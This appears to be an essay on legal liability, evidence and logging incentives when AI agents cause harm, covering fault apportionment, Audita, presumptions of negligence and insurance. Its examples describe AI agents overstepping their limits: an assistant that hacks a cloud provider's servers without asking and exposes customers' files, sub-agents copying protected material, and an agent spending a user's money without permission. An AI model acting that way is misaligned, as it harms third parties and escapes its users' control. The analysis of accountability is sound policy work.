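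A detailed log may be more useful in this dispute than in the employees' original claim, because the firms are now arguing only about what percentage of the loss each should bear. Such disputes could become more common if Congress makes both makers and users of advanced models liable for misuse, as several senators want, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

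Firms can also agree by contract in advance how to divide a loss. One way is an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's loss. If the provider had indemnified the developer, the provider would bear the developer's $100,000 as well as its own share. An indemnity from the bureau to the provider would now be worth almost nothing, because the bureau is bankrupt.

A disclaimer limits what one party to a contract owes the other. An audit right lets one firm inspect another's records, which could help the provider prove its contribution claim without a dispute over disclosure. An audit right helps little if the other firm deletes its logs after six months, so the contract should also set how long each firm keeps its logs and who holds the checkpoints.

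Under some contracts, who bears a loss can depend on a log's timestamps. In an example from IMDA's paper, a company lets AI agents buy goods and has staff review the purchases once a week. The company could negotiate a right to cancel any purchase within a week. The time of an order would then determine whether the company or the seller bears the cost of a mistake.

Some laws limit these arrangements. Colorado's SB 26-189 covers discrimination claims over important decisions that automated systems materially influence, such as hiring. According to Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*, the law divides liability between developer and deployer by relative fault, creates no new joint and several liability, and voids indemnities for a party's own violations. The developer owes nothing if the deployer used the system for an unintended purpose, so a record of how the deployer used it could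 clear the developer of liability. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 if the attorney general finishes the necessary rules by then, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*.

### How jurors choose percentages

People can agree on the facts and still divide the fault very differently. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in written cases involving AI. Of the 190 who passed the checks on both cases, 36% assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI system can't legally be at fault, and asked everyone to divide the fault again.

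Three participants had each assigned 10% of the blame for a leaked manuscript to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. The table shows how they divided the blame the second time, and what the deployer would owe on a $1,000,000 loss under several-only liability.

| Participant | Victim | Deployer | User | Deployer owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P167 | 10% | 55% | 35% | $550,000 |
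| P099 | 12% | 47% | 41% | $470,000 |
| P033 | 25% | 30% | 45% | $300,000 |

Participants had blamed the AI system in 97 judgements. In 71 of them, at least part of its share of the blame moved to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. Scaling up everyone else's share in proportion would explain many of these shifts, but in 26 judgements the victim or user received more than a proportional increase.

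These participants worked alone and online, while real jurors discuss a case before they decide. The experiment also didn't include logs. But a log full of an AI agent's reasoning might lead jurors to blame the agent first, and then to pass some of that blame to its user.

If courts treated AI agents like employees, the deployer would bear the agent's entire share of the fault. Adding that share to its own could also push the deployer over a state's threshold for joint and several liability. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania jury put 45% of the fault on an employer and 19% on its employee. The court added the two, and the 64% total made the employer jointly and severally liable under the state's 60% threshold.

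### Alice's assistant and five sets of records

In IMDA's test case, Alice uses an AI assistant supplied by Company Y. Her contact and card details are in a document hosted by cloud provider Z. When booking for a fitness class opens at midnight, Z's service is down for maintenance, so the assistant breaks into Z's servers to get the details without asking her. The hack prolongs the outage and makes other customers' files public, and some of those customers become victims of identity theft.

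The table below shows how five hypothetical sets of records would affect the claims, leaving aside doubts about whether Y or the developer owes Z and its customers a duty of care.

| Records available | Stronger | Weaker |
|---|---|---|
| No log | Y's attempts to blame Alice | Claims against Y and the developer |
| A chained log that only Y wrote | Claims against Y | Claims against Alice |
| Y's log, matched to Z's own record | Claims by customers whose files the assistant exposed | Claims by customers whose data leaked elsewhere |
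| A log showing that Alice had lifted the safeguard | Claims against Alice, including Y's claim for contribution | The argument that the assistant disobeyed her |
| Records showing that the developer knew of the tendency | Claims against the developer | Claims against Alice |

With no log, Alice has only her word that she told the assistant to ask first. Z and its customers can't tell whether she, Y or the developer made the important mistake. They could argue that Y was careless to sell an assistant without a log, but the missing log didn't cause the hack.

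Y's own log is most convincing where it weakens Y's case. If the log contains Alice's instruction and the commands the assistant then ran, a court has little reason to think Y invented them. The court should be more suspicious of an entry recording that Y showed Alice a specific warning, or of any entry that attributes the fault to the developer's model.

Z's record can confirm that the same commands reached its servers at the same times, and show which files the assistant opened and how much downtime the hack caused beyond the planned maintenance. But an ignored security alert in that record could give Z's customers a claim against it, so Z has its own interests to protect. IMDA's group also asked whether firms like Z should guard against AI agents specifically, for instance with a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep software out.

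Suppose the log contains a message from Alice at 23:40: "Don't wake me, just get me a place." This makes her look less careful, but it doesn't give the assistant permission to hack. Y and the developer would still have to explain why the assistant did something illegal. Alice could also argue that the assistant would have ignored the safeguard anyway, which an expert could test with repeated runs. Y has an obvious motive to invent the message afterwards, so a checkpoint from before the hack, or Alice's own copy of the conversation, could be crucial in showing whether it is genuine.

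A test report showing that the model breaks into systems when something blocks its task would make the hack easier for the developer to foresee. If the developer passed the report to Y, and Y told users only that the assistant might act unexpectedly, some of the blame would move to Y.

No court has set shares of fault in a case like this. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) calls the lack of established doctrine for failures by autonomous agents an open challenge, and IMDA's group expected dividing the loss to be difficult even if the victims could prove causation. The group considered having one firm pay the victims first and then seek contributions from the others, based partly on how much control each had. Z and its customers would get their money sooner, and the firms would argue over the technical evidence among themselves.

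### The Operational Agency Graph

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose drawing the causes of a harm as a graph. A court would mark a point for each person, company and AI agent involved, and connect the points with arrows for influences such as a design choice or an instruction. It would label each arrow with what happened, then give it a heavy, moderate or light weight.

Those judgements draw on three features of the AI agent. The goal its makers gave it is evidence of their intent, its ability to predict harm is evidence of what they could foresee, and its safeguards are evidence of their care. The graph can then trace the AI agent's behaviour to people and companies.

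In one example, a user asks an AI agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot launches other AI agents, which copy protected material. The developer had rewarded speed over legal compliance, its tests had predicted the copying, and its safeguards were easy to get around. The developer's arrow is therefore heavy and the user's is light. If the user had told CreatorBot to bypass a competitor's access restrictions, the user's arrow would be heavy too.

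The graph could help a judge organise a complicated case, but it doesn't convert "heavy" and "light" into percentages. Mukherjee and Chang leave the weights to the judge or jury and rely on ordinary comparative fault when both developer and user were careless. They apply the method to five real disputes but don't test whether different people would draw the same graph from the same evidence.

One of the disputes concerns a 2023 crash involving a Cruise robotaxi. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi misread the collision, tried to pull over and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet. The analysis concentrates on Cruise and its software and gives no weight to the human driver, though a court might well have to decide that driver's share of the loss.

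Mukherjee and Chang would also treat a developer as knowing about any risk flagged in its system's logs. This is reasonable if a warning had appeared in the logs for months. It is less fair to apply the rule to the assistant's remark that hacking Z was a high-impact action, because the model wrote it just before the hack, when nobody had time to read it.

### Audita and protection against false blame

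Du and Chen's Audita, the system in which AI agents sign their messages and cite earlier ones, also calculates responsibility, in five steps.

1. The operator defines the harm, such as "another client's payslips left the system". Audita follows the citations back to every message that might have contributed.
2. It discards commands whose effects never reached the harm, such as an email that the server rejected.
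3. It looks for the smallest set of changes that would have prevented the harm, and grades each participant's involvement.
4. It reruns the incident without each suspected cause, and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by a set amount.
5. It compares each participant's own messages with duties that someone registered in advance. It finds a participant culpable only if that participant both breached a duty and helped cause the harm.

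The grade is 1 / (*x* + *w*), where *x* is the number of messages in the cause and *w* is the number of other facts that the test has to hold fixed. If one email alone caused the leak, *x* is 1 and *w* is 0, so its sender gets a grade of 1. If two AI agents each emailed the file, preventing the leak would require removing both emails, so each sender gets ½.

These grades aren't shares of a loss. If the leak would not have happened without the actions of each of three participants, all three get a grade of 1, for a total of 3. Dividing a $1,000,000 loss in proportion to those grades would assign each a third, even if one had been reckless and another had made a minor mistake. Du and Chen state that their result is "not an apportionment of legal liability".

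Audita uses its duty check to protect participants from false blame. A dishonest participant can program its AI agent to wait for a particular message from an innocent participant before causing harm. That message is then a real cause of the harm, and every signature is valid. In 600 simulated attacks of this kind, Audita always gave the innocent participant a causal grade of 1 but never found it culpable, and it always named the attacker. Deleting evidence doesn't fully clear a participant, because Audita reports the gap and widens the range of possible grades.

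These guarantees depend on three assumptions: someone can rerun the system exactly, all influence between participants passes through the recorded channel, and nobody steals a signing key. Alice's assistant might not meet the first assumption if it ran on a commercial model that doesn't always give the same answer to the same input, in which case repeated runs would provide only statistical evidence.

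Du and Chen tested Audita on teams of AI models solving school mathematics problems. They measured error as the total difference between the grades a method reported and the correct ones. The version without access to the correct answers had an error of 0.159, compared with 0.589 for an AI model that read the record and named a culprit. In simulated incidents modelled on 42 real robot accidents, Audita made no errors. It also blamed nobody in 300 accidents without a culprit, while the AI judges named someone every time, although their instructions allowed the answer "none".

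The simulated tests define the correct answer using the same theory of causation as Audita, so a perfect score shows that the software applies the theory correctly, not that a court would agree with it. On 184 ordinary logs that nobody could rerun, a reduced version of Audita identified the responsible AI agent 40.8% of the time, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for AI judges. Most logs from real disputes would probably be like these.

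The choice of duties can also matter more than the record. When Du and Chen changed only the duties and kept the facts the same, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. A provider that registered very few duties for itself would rarely breach one, so a court would have to decide whether those duties amounted to reasonable care. It would also have to decide which firm is legally responsible for an AI agent that breached its duties.

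### Chains of AI agents from different firms

Linking an AI agent to a firm is harder when agents choose their own partners. Suppose the bureau's AI agent finds a mailing company's AI agent online and passes it the payslip job. Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, argues that existing law fits such cases poorly because no person chose the combination. In product liability cases, for example, courts usually distinguish the firm that assembled a product from the suppliers of its parts, but here software assembled the combination during the job. California's AB 316 would stop either firm from blaming its own AI agent's autonomy, but each could still blame the other firm.

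Srinivasan proposes logging, at every handoff, which AI agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which firm built it. A common identity standard would let a court verify which firm built the agent. The invented records below also list the files transferred.

| Field | Bureau's record | Mailing company's record |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent and builder | Payroll agent, built by the system provider | Mailing agent, built by the mailing company |
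| Instruction | Sent: "Email Harlow Dental its October payslips" | Received: the same text, with the same hash |
| Files | Gave access to the folder for all clients | Opened payslips_october_all_clients.pdf |
| Result | Received: "Sent with one attachment" | Returned the same message |

The two records suggest that both firms contributed to the leak. The bureau's AI agent shared too many files, and the mailing company's agent picked the wrong one. Each firm has a reason to blame the other, so the fields that match in both records are fairly reliable. If the two records had contained different hashes of the instruction, an investigator would know that someone had changed the text or that it had changed in transit.

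Srinivasan lists three ways for lawmakers to allocate liability across such a chain: joint and several liability, shares in proportion to fault, and a rebuttable presumption that the firm behind the coordinating AI agent is mainly responsible. Proportional shares depend most on the handoff records, because a jury needs to know what each firm's AI agent contributed.

Nguyen and colleagues favour joint and several liability for deployers and users who fail to take reasonable care with generative AI. They point out that Nevada and Oregon, which normally use several-only liability in negligence cases, make exceptions for some environmental harms. Their rule would protect the employees if the mailing company went bankrupt, but a firm with a small share of the fault might have to pay everyone's share. The rule wouldn't help victims whom jurors wrongly blame for their own losses, and the employees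 would still have to prove that each firm they sued was careless.

The presumption would help more when the handoff records are missing. The employees could start with the bureau's system provider, which built the coordinating AI agent, without first working out which agent made the mistake. The provider could rebut the presumption by showing that its AI agent had sent the right instruction and only Harlow Dental's file. It might need the mailing company's records to show this, but it can't have negotiated an audit right with a firm its AI agent found online a few seconds earlier.

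## What does each liability regime give firms a reason to record?

A firm decides what its AI agent records long before anyone sues. If a log would mostly help plaintiffs, the firm may be better off without one. The law can strengthen or reverse this incentive not to keep a log, as the example below shows with invented numbers.

### The firm's cheapest choice

Suppose a leak by the payroll bureau's AI agent would cost the victims $1,000,000. The chance of a leak in a given year is 5% if the bureau takes no care, and 1% if it spends $20,000 on restricting the agent's access and testing it. A good log, with full arguments, approvals and outside checkpoints, costs another $2,000. If the bureau was careless, the victims can prove it 30% of the time without the log and 80% with it. Courts never find the bureau negligent if it took care.

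Care is worth paying for because it cuts the expected harm from $50,000 a year to $10,000. But the bureau compares only its own costs, which the table gives for each combination of care and logging.

| Rule | Neither | Log only | Care only | Care and log | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence alone | $15,000 | $42,000 | $20,000 | $22,000 | Neither |
| Negligence, with an expected fine of $8,000 for not logging | $23,000 | $42,000 | $28,000 | $22,000 | Care and log |
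| Fault presumed when the log is missing | $50,000 | $42,000 | $30,000 | $22,000 | Care and log |
| Strict liability | $50,000 | $52,000 | $30,000 | $32,000 | Care only |
| Immunity for anyone who logs | $15,000 | $2,000 | $20,000 | $22,000 | Log only |

Under negligence alone, a careless bureau without a log expects to pay 5% × 30% × $1,000,000, or $15,000. Care costs $20,000, so the bureau does nothing. Keeping a log without taking care would be the worst option, because it would raise expected damages to $40,000. A careful bureau has no reason to keep a log either, since it can't lose in court.

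A duty to keep logs works only if the penalty is large enough. Care and a log together cost $7,000 more than doing nothing, so the expected fine must exceed $7,000. If the regulator catches one offender in ten, the actual fine must exceed $70,000. If the fine is smaller, the bureau will neither take care nor keep a log, because it would rather risk the fine.

Under the presumption, a bureau without a log pays for every leak, even if it was careful. Care without a log costs $20,000 plus 1% of $1,000,000, or $30,000. A log lowers this to $22,000 because the bureau can then prove that it took care.

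Strict liability also makes it cheaper for the bureau to take care, but the bureau can't use a log to escape liability, so the log is mainly useful for claiming contribution from other firms. A careful bureau expects to pay $10,000 a year in damages. The log is worth its $2,000 cost if it raises the share of those damages that the bureau can recover from others by more than 20 percentage points.

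Immunity for anyone who logs gives the worst result. The bureau buys the log and takes no care, and the victims bear the whole expected loss of $50,000. The log would often prove that the bureau was careless, but the victims could not use that proof to recover damages.

### Which results survive other numbers

The first result depends on how hard fault is to prove. Guerra, Luppi and Parisi (2022), in *Do presumptions of negligence incentivize optimal precautions?*, derive the general condition. If suing is worth the victim's while, a firm takes care under ordinary negligence only if

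*k* < *p*(1 − *α*)*j*

where *k* is the cost of care, *p* the chance of an accident without care, *α* the chance that the victim fails to prove fault, and *j* the loss. For the bureau, the right-hand side is $15,000 and care costs $20,000. Care becomes the cheaper option once victims can prove fault more than 40% of the time. Even then, the bureau would not log.

That changes if courts sometimes blame careful firms. Suppose they would wrongly hold a careful bureau liable for 30% of leaks without a log and 5% with one. The log would then save a careful bureau $2,500 a year in expected damages, slightly more than it costs. If victims could also prove carelessness half the time without a log, taking care and keeping a log would be the bureau's cheapest choice under negligence alone. Firms are therefore most likely to log voluntarily where carelessness is usually discovered even without a log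 and careful firms worry about being wrongly blamed.

A log can also be valuable outside court, for instance by helping engineers find bugs. If that help were worth more than $7,000 a year, the bureau would choose to take care and keep a log without any legal duty. A subsidy of that size would have the same effect. But the bureau might get most of the engineering benefit from a log it deletes after 30 days, which would be little help to victims who discover the leak later.

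Guerra and colleagues contrast their findings with an earlier result by Hay and Spier, that a presumption has no effect on care if evidence is always complete and accurate. In the bureau's case, if victims could always prove carelessness, care would already be worthwhile, and the presumption would only add the $2,000 cost of an unnecessary log. As proof gets harder, ordinary negligence becomes more like no liability, while a presumption of negligence becomes more like strict liability. The case for a presumption is therefore strongest where victims can't see what happened, as is often true with AI agents.

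However, the presumption protects a careless bureau if it can produce a log that makes it look careful. Suppose a doctored log leaves victims with a 10% chance of proving carelessness. A careless bureau would then expect to pay $7,000, including the log, compared with $22,000 for honest care. For the presumption to work in this example, victims' chance of proving carelessness must be at least 40%. Guerra and colleagues likewise find that a presumption of negligence can amount to no liability if injurers can easily fake evidence of their own care. They expect the other side's scrutiny to catch some fakes, but the other side needs something to check the log against, such as an outside checkpoint or an independent record.

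Caps and bankruptcy limit what a firm can lose, which can also remove its reason to take care. Members of IMDA's group suggested a numerical cap as one way to limit strict liability, along with restricting it to high-risk uses or to victims only one or two steps removed from the firm. If the most the bureau can lose is $300,000, strict liability costs it $15,000 a year without care and $23,000 with care, so it takes none. Under either strict liability or the presumption, care is worthwhile only if the bureau can lose at least $500,000.

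Liability also affects how much firms use AI agents. Suppose the agent saves the bureau $25,000 a year. Under the presumption, the bureau spends $22,000 on care and a log and keeps using the agent, although the victims' expected loss brings the total cost to $32,000. Under strict liability, the bureau would face at least $30,000 in costs and stop using the agent. According to *Presumption of Negligence* (Guerra, Luppi and Parisi, 2024), a presumption influences activity levels, care and investment in evidence technology. The paper proposes choosing presumptions partly by asking who is the "best discovery-bearer". For an AI agent, that would often be the firm that runs it.

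Liability that deters harmful uses can also deter useful ones. *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2011) describes the choice of how much proof to require as a trade-off between deterring harm and not discouraging desirable activity. *A Theory of Legal Presumptions* (Bernardo, Talley and Welch, 2000) finds a similar trade-off. In its model, strong presumptions in favour of defendants prevent lawsuits but encourage carelessness, while strong presumptions in favour of claimants do the reverse.

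### Do firms really avoid keeping records?

The best evidence comes from hospitals. *Electronic Discovery and the Adoption of Information Technology* (Miller and Tucker, 2011) studied US hospitals from 1994 to 2007, as some states adopted rules that made electronic records easier to use in lawsuits. Hospitals were about a third less likely to adopt electronic medical records once their state had such a rule. The effect was stronger in states with more malpractice claims of the kind these records could support, which suggests hospitals were reacting to the legal risk.

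One case shows why hospitals had reason to fear electronic records. A patient left quadriplegic after an operation first blamed the surgeon, but the lawsuit changed direction when a timestamp in the electronic record cast doubt on whether the anaesthetist had been present throughout. Records can also mislead. When a radiologist in Arizona opened a patient's file to prepare for questioning, doing so created a timestamp suggesting that someone had just modified the file.

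This is good support for the first row of the table, but a hospital that avoided electronic records could still use paper. An AI agent already runs on software that can record its actions, so a firm is more likely to leave out fields or delete entries early than to keep no log. Miller and Tucker caution that their result is not a reason to oppose using electronic evidence in court, since such evidence may help identify and penalise negligent doctors.

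Guerra and Parisi (2022) argue in *Investing in Private Evidence* that courts would see more evidence if people could keep their own recordings secret, because more people would then record. Their main example is the dashcam. Courts in much of Europe rarely let one side search the other's records for useful evidence, and many European insurers give discounts for dashcams. In the US, where the other side can demand the footage, they found no insurer that offered a discount.

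The comparison is anecdotal, and the extra evidence would be one-sided. If the bureau could keep its log secret, the employee would see the log only when it cleared the bureau. Guerra and Parisi suggest that judges might even have to avoid drawing conclusions from a refusal to disclose, in order to protect the incentive to record. The EU's Product Liability Directive instead presumes a defect when a manufacturer refuses to disclose evidence. A presumption seems better for AI agents, because a firm gains nothing from hiding its log if the court treats a hidden log as a missing one. Parisi, Pi and Guerra similarly argue in *Access to Evidence in Private International Law* that disclosure rules and the burden of proof together affect how much people invest in evidence.

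Firms may also avoid learning about risks when negligence rules penalise them for ignoring a danger they found but not for failing to look. Guerra and Parisi cite a 1992 paper by the economist Steven Shavell on such rules. Duties to report have the same problem. On 9 October 2026, the Trump administration's AI task force said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). A developer can't disclose an incident it never noticed, so the duty could reward weak monitoring unless the developer also has a duty to monitor.

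### Keeping investigations confidential

After a cyberattack, lawyers often run the investigation so that the results stay confidential under attorney–client privilege, which protects communications with a lawyer about legal advice. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) found that these lawyers frequently tell forensic firms not to recommend improvements, and routinely refuse to share written findings with insurers, regulators or the police. As a result, both the attacked company and everyone else learn less from the incident.

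In *Preserving Privilege in Cyber Incident Response*, the law firm Shumaker advises companies to preserve relevant material, but to keep written messages factual and restrained and to prefer oral briefings by lawyers for the most sensitive legal analysis. This is sensible for a company expecting a lawsuit, but if the bureau's engineers discussed the AI agent's choice of the wrong file only in such briefings, the next engineer to change the agent might never learn why it made that choice.

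Schwarcz and colleagues propose a new privilege that would cover a firm's response to an incident and its internal communications about it, but not its earlier security measures, according to Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022). For the payroll leak, the bureau's analysis in late November would be confidential, while the action log, the permission settings and any test results from September would remain available to the employee. This looks like a good division for AI agents generally, because an expert could still use the facts to form an opinion of what went wrong without seeing the bureau's own.

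By the late 1990s, more than 20 US states had laws that kept companies' environmental audits confidential or waived penalties for violations that companies found and disclosed. Supporters argued that companies would otherwise not look for violations. The Environmental Protection Agency opposed the laws, partly because they restricted public access to information about pollution. An equivalent law for AI agents would need to exclude the action log, or a firm could make its log confidential by calling it part of an audit.

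### Recording the wrong things

Rewarding firms for keeping "a log" encourages them to record only what helps them. The bureau could keep genuine records of every approval by its staff and every warning it gave users, but none of the alerts it ignored or the actions its AI agent attempted before the one that worked. To prevent this, courts could apply a presumption to each missing fact instead of to the log as a whole. For example, if the log didn't record what the approval screen displayed, the court would presume that the screen hadn't displayed the attachment's name.

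That rule would push firms towards the opposite problem of recording everything in case a court asks for it. Ransbotham, Overby and Jernigan (2021), in *Electronic Trace Data and Legal Outcomes*, point out that claims might settle faster with detailed electronic records because the facts are clearer, or more slowly because someone has to read all the records. People in the industry told Miller and Tucker that IT and forensic experts add about 50% to the cost of defending a malpractice case.

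Victims face such costs too, and often have much less money. In Guerra and colleagues' model, victims present evidence only if doing so costs less than they expect to gain. An employee who lost $10,000 and has an 80% chance of winning with the log can expect to gain $8,000. If an expert charges $9,000 to read the log, the claim isn't worth bringing. A short list of required fields in a standard format would therefore help this employee more than a complete record of the AI agent's actions.

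### Workers and users

Approval times and refusal rates help a court judge whether Chen was careless, but the bureau could also use them to rank its staff by speed. The bureau has more to gain from recording Chen's actions than its managers', because a record of who set the daily quota could be evidence that the bureau itself was at fault.

The provider of Alice's assistant has a similar reason to keep all of her messages, since any of them might show that she caused the harm. Most would be about ordinary errands, but some would be about her health or money. A rule that rewards logging without limiting what firms do with the log would give the provider a good excuse to keep every message.

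As Guerra and Parisi explain, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2018 that drivers may not use dashcams to continuously record and store ordinary driving, because this violates other people's rights. Recording is acceptable if something such as sharp braking triggers it and the device keeps deleting the rest. An AI agent could similarly store full details only when it pays someone, deletes something or sends data outside the firm. However, the firm would have to choose the right triggers in advance. Under this rule, the bureau would have kept the payroll email, but perhaps not the earlier search in which the agent picked the wrong file.

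Lawmakers could also limit the use of logs, for instance by barring employers from using approval times to discipline staff unless someone has suffered harm. The bureau would still have the evidence for a lawsuit but would have less reason to watch Chen all day.

### Small firms and open models

Much of the cost of a good log is fixed, so it burdens small firms more. Suppose a smaller payroll firm could cause only $100,000 of harm and needs only $2,000 of care, but the log still costs $2,000. Under the presumption, care and a log would cost it $4,000, while care without a log would cost $3,000, including expected payments for leaks. The firm would take care, skip the log and pay for every leak, including those that a larger careful firm could avoid paying for. Miller and Tucker found evidence that the new disclosure rules deterred smaller hospitals the most, perhaps for a similar reason.

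Lawmakers would do better to make logging cheap than to exempt small firms, because those firms' victims lose just as much from a leak and, under an exemption, would again have to prove fault without a log. If the system provider built the log into its product and spread the cost over many customers, the smaller firm might pay $200 instead of $2,000, and taking care and keeping a log would become its cheapest choice.

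A developer that releases an open model can't log the model's tool calls, because other people run it on their own computers. A presumption against the developer whenever a log was missing would make it strictly liable for what strangers did with its model, including those who had removed its safeguards. The presumption should instead apply to the deployer or system provider, which can keep the log. The law could still reasonably require the developer to keep records of its own training and tests.

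### Trading protection for transparency

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes three approaches to harm by AI agents. The stick is ordinary liability, the carrot is immunity for firms that accept audits or publish information, and the net is a fund that compensates victims regardless of fault.

Haykel would strengthen the threat of liability with a presumption against the developer. If a victim showed that an AI agent caused harm by departing from published reliability methods or industry best practice, the developer would have to prove that it had complied or had used reasonable safeguards. Haykel argues that developers can often prevent harm more cheaply than users can. But a victim may need a log to show the departure, so a presumption triggered by a missing log would help victims more when the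 evidence is poor.

The main federal example of offering developers protection from liability in exchange for disclosure is the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025. It would protect developers from civil liability for errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor, lawyer or accountant, uses their product to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification and keep both up to date. The model card describes the product's training data, test results and known limitations, among other things. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including its system prompt. The developer could redact trade secrets only if they were unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would also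 have to tell professionals how the product can fail.

The Act wouldn't cover the original payroll leak, because Chen isn't a licensed professional. But suppose the bureau hires a licensed accountant, who checks the payroll run with an AI agent that misses the mixed-up file. If the agent's supplier had met the Act's conditions, neither the bureau nor the employees could recover damages from the supplier for that error. They would have to sue the accountant, who would have a stronger reason to keep a log of the review. The Act doesn't require anyone to record what the AI agent did.

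*Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* argues that current law exposes developers to legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and that differing state rules discourage investment. The first argument has some merit, since an accountant knows the client's affairs and can check the result. But the experiments on automation bias suggest that professionals miss many of an AI's mistakes, so it is risky to make them the only people liable.

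Haykel objects that AI companies don't yet have settled standards for what to disclose, so professionals may get incomplete or outdated information. To address this, the Act requires a model card at least as rigorous as those of the developer's peers, but that doesn't help much if the whole industry's model cards are poor. The Act also excludes reckless and wilful misconduct from the immunity.

The update rule could unintentionally discourage developers from looking for failures, which is the problem Shavell identified. A developer has 30 days to update its documents after it releases a new version or "discovers a new and material failure mode". If it misses the deadline and the delay causes harm, it loses its immunity for that harm. A developer that doesn't look for failures can avoid the deadline that a discovery would trigger. A court might treat deliberate ignorance as recklessness, but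 a victim would have to prove it from the developer's own records.

Haykel also discusses California's SB 813, a 2025 bill under which the state's attorney general would license private organisations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would get a defence against claims for injury and property damage. This protection would depend on an audit of how the developer manages risk, unlike immunity for anyone who logs. Haykel mainly objects that certifiers would compete for developers' business and so might go easy on them. The attorney general could revoke a certifier's licence, but might lack the expertise to know when to do so. An audit could also be out of date within weeks.

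A certificate that required real care and a log would cost the bureau $22,000, while carrying on without either costs it $15,000. A voluntary scheme would therefore probably attract firms that were already careful and miss the ones that weren't, unless the law also made staying outside more expensive.

Haykel suggests three ways to limit the immunity: restrict it to certain uses, as the RISE Act does; cap damages instead of abolishing them; or apply it only to claims by customers, so that strangers can still sue. The third would protect the payroll employees, who never agreed to anyone's use of an AI agent.

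A cap is less promising by itself. Under negligence alone, a cap below $325,000 for firms that log would give the bureau a reason to buy a log, but not to take care. With a higher cap, it wouldn't buy the log either. A cap above $500,000 works when combined with a presumption against firms without logs, because the bureau then has enough to lose from carelessness and can't escape liability by recording nothing.

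A compensation fund suits small losses that nobody would sue over. In February 2025, for example, OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission. Haykel proposes testing such funds in narrow areas such as unauthorised payments, where a basic log could show whether the user had approved the purchase. The US vaccine injury programme, which has paid more than $4 billion since the 1980s, works in a similar way.

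If every firm paid a flat fee into such a fund, the bureau would have no financial reason to take care or keep a log. Haykel acknowledges this risk and points to the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which can pay victims first and then recover the money from whoever was responsible. The log would matter again when the fund tried to recover the money. A fund that handles many claims could also afford the expert who was too expensive for one employee.

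### What insurers want

Insurers have started to limit their exposure to AI. In 2025, the US insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of liability policy, including those that cover directors and professional mistakes. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, instead offers cover for AI agents that pass an audit against its own standard, which includes logging the agents' actions.

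An insurer could require a log as a condition of cover, but under negligence alone its interests are much the same as the firm's. If the bureau is careless, its insurer expects to pay $15,000 a year without a log and $40,000 with one. The insurer would prefer the bureau to take care, but even waiving the premium would save the bureau only $15,000, less than the $20,000 that care costs.

Under strict liability, however, the insurer would expect to pay $50,000 for a careless bureau and $10,000 for a careful one, so it could offer a large discount for care and would want to check that the bureau had earned it. A $2,000 log is a cheap way to check. The table leaves out this use of logs because its figures are for a bureau that pays its own damages. The dashcam discounts fit the same reasoning, because insurers give them where they expect the recordings to reduce payouts.

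Exclusions work against this, because an insurer that doesn't cover AI agents has no reason to ask how a firm supervises them. They also limit what victims can recover to what the firm owns. If the bureau had only $300,000 and no insurance, even strict liability wouldn't make taking care worthwhile, and the victims of a $1,000,000 leak would lose at least $700,000.
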